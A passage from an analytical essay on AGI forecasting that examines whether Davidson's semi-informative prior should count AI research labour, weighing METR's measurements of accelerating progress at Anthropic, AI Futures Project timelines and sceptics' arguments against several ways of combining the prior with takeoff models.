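where E₀ is the level at which AI does half of the tasks and v sets how steep the curve is. The 1 is the human workforce, and the second term is AI labour per human researcher. AI labour is thus a power of technology, as in the feedback equation, and v does the job of χ. One difference is that AI labour here multiplies the number of people instead of the number of chips. As its title says, the model predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

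The AI Futures Project's model is the most elaborate and most frequently revised of the three. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. To estimate how much effective compute this takes, the model originally relied on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of coding tasks AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

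They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift by estimating how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles and extending the trend until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Since (uplift − 1) is the number of AI researcher-years added per human researcher-year, they are projecting the same quantity that a forecaster would add to Davidson's count, but only for coding.

The model's dates have moved quickly:

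- In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. They had found that time horizons were doubling every four months or so instead of every five and a half, and Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.
- In August, the dates became only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. At this later milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
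- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that all of them now expected that milestone during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI down.

Most of the last change came from a single new measurement, METR's November assessment of Anthropic. The update, which was published quickly, says that its modelling may contain errors but that these are unlikely to undermine the main conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

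A Superhuman AI Researcher is not yet AGI as defined here, since it need not match people at tasks other than AI research. The two forecasts differ by more than the gap between about 2032 and 2027, because the first date is for AI doing 99% of the work and the second is for AI systems that outperform the best human researchers.

### Evidence that the loop has started

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". That term is the usual name for the loop, but people use it for very different things. In a July note for METR (2026), Cunningham and another member of his group point out that some people mean any feedback from AI to AI research, others mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others mean research done without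 people.

Only the first of these is clearly happening. AI systems help to build their successors, so Amodei is right on the broadest meaning. But in the growth equation, more than that has to happen before s matters much to the forecast. Evidence of it would be a rise in the pace of progress that growth in other inputs can't explain.

METR looked for such a rise when it assessed Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main result, which is that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and saw no significant bottlenecks that would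 prevent further acceleration.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The estimate also relies on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, where a narrow acceleration would show up first.

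According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's figures, taken at face value, imply that AI makes Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast. With λ at 0.5, that speedup corresponds to an uplift of about 2.9, well above the central estimate of 2 for leading companies but within its range. Spread over the 16 or more ECI points gained since early 2025, the uplift is at most 7% per point, less than half the 15% that a self-sustaining loop would need if r is 1.

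So a company can double its pace of progress while the loop remains too weak to sustain itself. Anthropic's progress could have accelerated because it ran far more AI researchers on far more chips, and that acceleration would stop when the supply of chips stopped growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the compute that runs AI researchers is a separate input. Showing that s times AI's share exceeds 1 would require estimating how much of the acceleration would have happened without the extra chips.

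Anthropic's staff report a stronger trend. Those using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If these estimates were accurate and the newer model were less than about 4.5 ECI points better than Mythos 5, the gain would pass the 15% threshold. But the estimates come from informal polls and interviews, and such reports have overstated AI's help before.

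In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said that it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up research, and that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

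### Evidence that it is too weak

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. That would put its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. The second of the two routes above gives the same range if running AI researchers takes 10% of research spending. Naam expects AI progress to remain extremely rapid, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated that progress.

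Naam's main evidence is the length of research tasks that AI completes without help. In OpenAI's records for January to July 2026, models succeeded without human intervention on 86% of requests that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes, and July's results were no better than those for the whole period. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of three hours, and extrapolating from ECI scores gives about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Naam's November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that newer data from OpenAI and Google show the gap widening.

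These figures are good evidence that research done without people is some way off. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback, because a task that needed one quick correction counts as a failure in Naam's measure but still adds most of its hours to the count of researcher-years. Researchers may also give agents messier tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Still, if AI labour were doubling every few months, one would expect the horizon at OpenAI to have lengthened noticeably between January and July, and it did not.

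Other sceptics point to diminishing returns to research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This supports a φ below 1 and a modest r, but it doesn't rule out a runaway, since s also depends on χ. In the same article, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view, arguing that AI research resembles mathematics, where answers are easy to check and AI went from useless to better than the best people within a few years. If he is right, χ could be much larger for the next generation of systems than the record so far suggests.

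Cunningham's group takes a position between these. In the July note, the two authors call the paper's calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list possible bottlenecks in data, chips and experiments, don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A forecaster who takes that uncertainty seriously can't use a single value of s. In the five-year example, giving s = 0.5 a 90% weight and s = 1.2 a 10% weight raises the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 from 16% to 24%. The runaway case, s = 1.2, accounts for two fifths of that 24%.

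## Is a prior that counts AI labour still an outside view?

A prior that counts AI labour takes an outside view of how much research AGI needs and an inside view of how much research will happen. Davidson's method gives a chance of AGI for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and adding AI labour does not change those chances. But to forecast AGI by a particular year, we also have to estimate the number of doublings by then, which depends on how capable AI systems become if their labour counts.

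### Does the prior collapse into a takeoff model?

Davidson uses the term "outside view" broadly, to cover anything that doesn't depend on how someone might build AGI, and he explicitly allows projections of future inputs. Epoch AI distinguishes inside from outside views by how much a forecast assumes about AI development. Its example of an inside view is a report by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, which assumes that computing power for training is the main bottleneck. Davidson's prior makes very few such assumptions.

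By that standard, a projection of AI labour belongs to the inside view. A forecaster can project human headcounts by extending past ones, but projecting AI labour to 2036 requires estimating how many chips will run AI researchers, which research tasks those AI researchers will be able to do, and how quickly their work will improve their successors. Takeoff models use the same three estimates. Once a takeoff model has produced a number of doublings, m, the prior only converts m into a probability, m/(28.7 + m), where 28.7 is the number of failed doublings, imaginary and real, up to the end of 2026.

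The prior then loses much of its value as a check. Two forecasts that share no assumptions support each other when they agree. If m comes from METR's model, the prior shares some of that model's assumptions, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence for either.

The best reply is that counting AI labour doesn't change the 28.7. That figure comes from the record of ambitious research projects and from 70 years without AGI, and someone who rejects every takeoff model can still accept it. Davidson's compute priors also depend on forecasts already. He assumed that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and that the largest training run would then cost between $100 million and $100 billion. Even a count of human researchers alone assumes a growth rate for the workforce. If projecting inputs turned a prior into a takeoff model, only his calendar-year prior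 would still be an outside view.

This reply shows that the difference is one of degree, but it still matters. With Davidson's central inputs, the thousandfold range in training costs moves the compute result from 7.0% to 13%. The AI labour projections considered earlier move the ten-year result from 5% to 43%, and a runaway takes it to 100%. The result therefore depends mostly on the prior when the amount of AI labour is small, and mostly on the projection when it is large.

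### Work already done and work still to come

Counting past AI labour raises none of these difficulties. A laboratory's accounts show what it spent on running AI researchers last year, and a forecaster can convert that spending into researcher-years, though perhaps inaccurately, without predicting how AI will develop.

However, past AI labour can only lower the chance per doubling, because none of it has produced AGI. Through 2026 it adds less than a twentieth of a doubling, so the effect is tiny, but it could grow. Suppose AI labour grows tenfold a year until the end of 2031, which adds 8.8 doublings, and AGI still hasn't arrived. The next doubling would then have a 2.6% chance of success, compared with 3.3% if only people had done the research.

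The AI labour that a forecaster can measure makes AGI look slightly harder, so any increase in the forecast comes from future labour. Forecasters should publish the projected doublings separately from the probability, so that readers who distrust the projection can substitute their own.

### A million times the research and no AGI

Large projections of AI labour also lead to a contradiction. If R in 2036 were a million times what people alone would have produced, the formula would give AGI a 43% chance. The other 57% would go to a world where AI systems had done almost all of that research but AGI did not exist, and such a world is hard to describe.

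Only AI could increase research a millionfold, and because of bottlenecks, it would have to do nearly all of the tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, a millionfold increase is impossible until AI does 99.9% of them. (At 1 or above, there is no such threshold.) Research tasks include planning, writing, explaining results and judging other people's ideas. AI that did all of this cheaply enough to supply a million times the human effort would come close to meeting the definition of AGI.

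AI systems that can do research might still fall short of AGI because they are poor at teaching children or negotiating a contract, and a laboratory might not bother to train them for those tasks. But with so much research labour available, developers could presumably direct some of it to the remaining tasks. A 10% chance that AGI would still not exist seems easier to defend than 57%.

The correction can change the forecast substantially. Suppose a forecaster gives the millionfold projection a 30% chance and otherwise expects only human research. If the chance of AGI by 2036 under that projection is 43%, as the formula gives, the overall chance is 16%. If it is 90%, the overall chance is 31%, with 27 points coming from the belief that AI will take over research and only four from the prior. This is the strongest version of the collapse argument, because a takeoff forecast almost replaces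 the prior.

The forecaster could also resolve the contradiction in the other direction. If AI that can replace researchers is nearly as hard to build as AGI, the prior can also help estimate how soon such AI will arrive. With AI labour at today's levels, the prior implies about a 6% or 7% chance of AGI within ten years, so a 30% chance of fully automated research needs a justification from outside the prior.

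Changing the prior's settings won't solve the problem. Davidson warns that his method works badly with an end-point, a level of effort by which success is very likely. His distributions have long tails, so forcing most of the probability to fall before an end-point pushes it towards the start of the range. In his example, AGI needs at least 10²⁰ computing operations and has a 90% chance of needing no more than 10⁴⁰. The method then gives more than a 50% chance of AGI by 10²³, three orders of magnitude into a range of twenty.

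The same thing happens with research effort. The millionfold projection contains 21.4 doublings. For AGI to have a 90% chance by that point, we would have to cut the 28.7 failed doublings to 2.4. Ten years of purely human research would then have a 39% chance of producing AGI, instead of 5%.

For cases with an end-point, Davidson recommends a log-uniform distribution, which gives each doubling the same share of the total probability. Spreading 90% evenly over 21.4 doublings gives 6.3% for ten years of human research and 48% for the thousandfold projection. These figures look more sensible, but the distribution would also make AGI very likely after a millionfold increase in *human* research, and there is no argument for that. AGI is likely in the millionfold world because machines do the research, and no distribution over effort alone can represent that.

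### What the trial count leaves out

AI's ability to do research is evidence of how far the field has come, apart from any extra trials it adds. If AI does about a quarter of all research, the uplift is about 1.3, and if it stays at that level, the ten-year forecast rises from 5.0% to 5.8%. That increase accounts only for the extra trials.

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of such a sign. It is how many times more likely a fact is if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't, and a forecaster multiplies the odds of AGI by it. Moving from 5.0% to 5.8% corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2. Hardly anyone would accept that the news should count for so little, because that would mean AI doing a quarter of the research in 2026 is almost as likely in a world where AGI is centuries away as in one where it is imminent.

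The news could still mislead, because AI that writes nearly all the code but can't choose a research problem may be further from AGI than its share of the work suggests. For the version of his model in which AGI requires several independent abilities, Davidson also asks what would follow if we knew how many were missing in 2020. Using Laplace's 1/2 as the first-trial probability for each, he gets a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one is missing, 4% if two are, and 0.8% if three are. The last figure is the same whether the field started with three abilities to find or a thousand, because if they are independent, finding 997 is no evidence about the other three. Davidson gives this example to illustrate how aggressive the independence assumption is, and real abilities are surely related.

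This bears on a common objection to the whole method, that inventions don't have a constant chance of success. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb, however many of them had tried, but by the late nineteenth century somebody was almost bound to. Although trial and error still mattered when Thomas Edison tested thousands of materials for the filament, his attempts plainly had a better chance than any in ancient Greece.

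Davidson tested how much this matters by modelling AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. After about 50 years of effort, this model's yearly chance of success was within a factor of two of his simpler model's. The models agree because the forecaster has no idea how many steps remain, and there could be just one. This defence of the simpler model is weaker for a forecaster who counts AI labour, because measuring what AI contributes to research requires learning which parts of research it can do. That forecaster is therefore no longer ignorant about the remaining steps.

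Davidson distinguishes between whether his method applies and whether it is useful. One could form a prior for the release date of the next iPhone, but it would be pointless if Apple had already announced the date. AI labour moves AGI some way towards the iPhone case. Nobody has announced a date for AGI, but as AI does more of the research, the evidence the prior excludes becomes more informative relative to the count of researcher-years.

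### Count people, then adjust for what AI can do

The simplest compromise is to leave AI labour out of the prior and treat it as evidence afterwards. For AGI by the end of 2036, the forecaster starts from the 5.0% prior that counts only human research. Suppose they judge that AI would be doing a quarter of the research by now in half of the worlds where AGI arrives by 2036, but in only a twentieth of the others. Observing that share of AI research then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the forecast to 34%.

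This keeps judgment about AI out of the prior and puts it all in one visible place, but that judgment now determines the answer. A ratio of 3 would give 14%, and there is only one history of AI from which to estimate the ratio. The ratio of 10 also includes the effect of the extra research, so anyone who has already counted the extra trials must reduce it to about 8.5.

### Fix a schedule in advance

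The forecaster could also write down a path for AI labour in advance and stick to it. At the end of 2026, for example, they might say that AI does 0.3 researcher-years for each human one and that its labour will double every two years. R then doubles 2.5 times by 2036, which gives an 8% chance of AGI. If AI labour doubles every year instead, the chance is 16%.

Davidson treated spending on computation similarly, giving roughly equal weight to a cautious path and an aggressive one. A fixed schedule stops the forecaster from raising the projection whenever an impressive system comes out, which would add evidence about AI's achievements to the prior without acknowledging it. It also makes the forecast easy to check later.

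But the choice between doubling every year and every two years still needs a reason, and the only good reasons come from evidence about AI. The schedule could also be badly wrong. If AI labour in 2027 turned out to be ten times the scheduled figure, someone who kept to the schedule would be ignoring a measured input, which even Davidson's isolated forecaster is allowed to know. The sensible fix is to replace each year's scheduled figure with the measured one when the year ends, but keep the planned growth rate. This reduces the error, though a growth rate that has just proved badly wrong is a poor guide to the next nine years.

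### Hand over to a takeoff model

A forecaster could use the prior while AI's share of research is small and switch to a takeoff model when that share passes a set level, such as half. The prior works best when research effort changes gradually, and a takeoff model has more evidence to draw on once AI does much of the research.

Switching from the prior to the takeoff model can make the forecast jump even when nothing surprising has happened. If AI labour doubles every two years from 0.3 researcher-years for each human one, it reaches half of all research at the end of 2031. Just before that, the prior would give a 4.6% chance of AGI in the following five years. If the takeoff model gave a 40% chance, the forecast would rise almost ninefold at the switch.

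A forecaster who expects that jump should already include it in today's forecast. There is a 3.6% chance of AGI before the switch and, if it hasn't arrived by then, a 40% chance afterwards, which makes 42% by the end of 2036. The prior alone gives 8%. So a planned switch to the takeoff model means that model already determines most of today's forecast, unless the forecaster doubts that AI will reach the threshold. A gradual switch would avoid a sudden jump but would still have the same problem, because the forecaster could predict which way the forecast would move.

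### Forecast the automation of AI research first

The last compromise, which Davidson suggests for projects with clear precursors, is to apply the prior to an earlier event. A forecast of when people will colonise Mars is of little use because we can already see that it won't happen in the next few years, but a forecast of when unmistakable signs of a coming colony will appear might be useful. He credits the idea to Fallenstein and Mennen, who applied it to AGI in 2013.

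The natural precursor to AGI is AI that can do all AI research as well and as cheaply as people. AGI can't come before it, since AI research is a cognitive task. So the forecaster can use the prior to estimate the chance of automated research, use a takeoff model to estimate the chance that AGI follows in time, and multiply the two.

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/200 a year for automated research, compared with 1/300 for AGI. That makes 22.6 failed doublings by the end of 2026 instead of 28.7. With a lasting uplift of 2, automated research has a 9% chance of arriving by 2036. If AGI then has an 80% chance of following before the end of that year, the forecast for AGI is 7%.

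This avoids the contradiction over the millionfold projection. Enormous amounts of AI labour appear only after the precursor, where the takeoff model accounts for them, so forecasters never have to count automated researchers' work as ordinary trials in the prior. Of the four compromises, this one separates the roles of the prior and the takeoff model most clearly.

Its weak point is the 1/200, which is invented. Davidson concedes that his way of choosing first-trial probabilities may be too coarse to reflect small changes in the goal. His main comparable cases are technologies that a serious field is trying to build, a description that fits AGI since 1956 much better than it fits automated AI research. The precursor may also have precursors that are already visible. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project came to expect a closely related milestone during 2027, and evidence that could justify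 such a view would far outweigh a prior of 9% for a whole decade.

### Weighting several rules

Each rule has a serious drawback, so a forecaster may prefer to spread weight over several. Davidson calls such a set of weights a hyperprior and argues that the weights must change as failures accumulate.

He explains why with the example of a red button. On one theory each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and on the other the button never makes one. Someone who gives each theory half the weight, and never revises this, puts the chance of a sound at 25% for every press, or 58% over three presses. This contradicts their belief that there is a 50% chance the button is silent forever. After one silent press, the weight on the first theory should fall from a half to a third, and it should fall again after each further silent press.

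For AGI, the forecaster multiplies each rule's initial weight by the probability the rule gave to the failure to develop AGI so far, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The initial weights must ignore that failure, or it would count twice. When Davidson split the weight equally between calendar years and researcher-years, the weight on researcher-years fell to 44% by 2020, because that rule had given a higher probability to AGI by then. The weight on the most aggressive compute rule he tried fell from 50% to 23%.

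The same procedure applies to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. If that possibility starts with a weight of 20% alongside the researcher-year rule, its weight rises to 28% by 2020, and the forecast for 2036 drops from 7.9% to 5.7%. A millionfold increase in research that still produced no AGI would raise the weight only to about 41%, another sign of how little the formula updates on such a failure.

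We cannot decide whether to count AI labour by updating on the past failure to develop AGI. AI did so little research before 2026 that the rules with and without AI labour gave about the same probability, 63%, to there being no AGI by the end of that year. Davidson found that rules with late start dates lose little weight in such an update, or even gain some, because few of their trials have had time to fail. A rule that counts AI labour has a similar advantage because the high probabilities it gives to AGI are all for future years, so its weight depends on the arguments for it rather than on its record.

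A track record for choosing between the two rules would build up slowly. Suppose the rule that counts AI labour and the rule that leaves it out start with equal weight at the end of 2026, and AI labour then grows tenfold a year. The first gives a 24% chance of AGI by the end of 2031 and the second gives 2.6%, for an average of 13%. If AGI had not arrived by then, the rule that counts AI labour would still have 44% of the weight.

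The weight on a takeoff model, by contrast, should change only in response to what happens after the model is published. Its designers already knew that AGI had not arrived, and they chose parameters to fit the progress they had seen. A model from 2026 should therefore gain no weight for correctly implying that there was no AGI in 1990.

A researcher-year rule that takes its estimate of AI labour from a takeoff model depends on the same projection as that model, just as two priors can depend on the same supply of chips. It is better to decide first how much weight to give the projection, and then divide that weight between the model and the rule.

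The way forecasts are combined also matters. One comment under *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a discussion of a review of Cotra's report, notes that if AGI has to meet several conditions, its date is the latest of their dates. Alternative forecasts of the same event should instead be mixed, by drawing from each in proportion to its weight. Another comment describes weighting estimates by their precision. For example, if two bell-shaped forecasts are centred on 2030 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, precision weighting gives a forecast centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of about 7 years. An equal mixture has the same centre but a standard deviation of about 14 years.

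The versions of Davidson's prior with and without AI labour share a start date, a first-trial probability and a record of failure, so they are not the independent measurements of the same date that would justify a narrower combined forecast. Precision weighting would count the shared evidence twice and make the forecaster more confident exactly where the rules for counting AI labour disagree.
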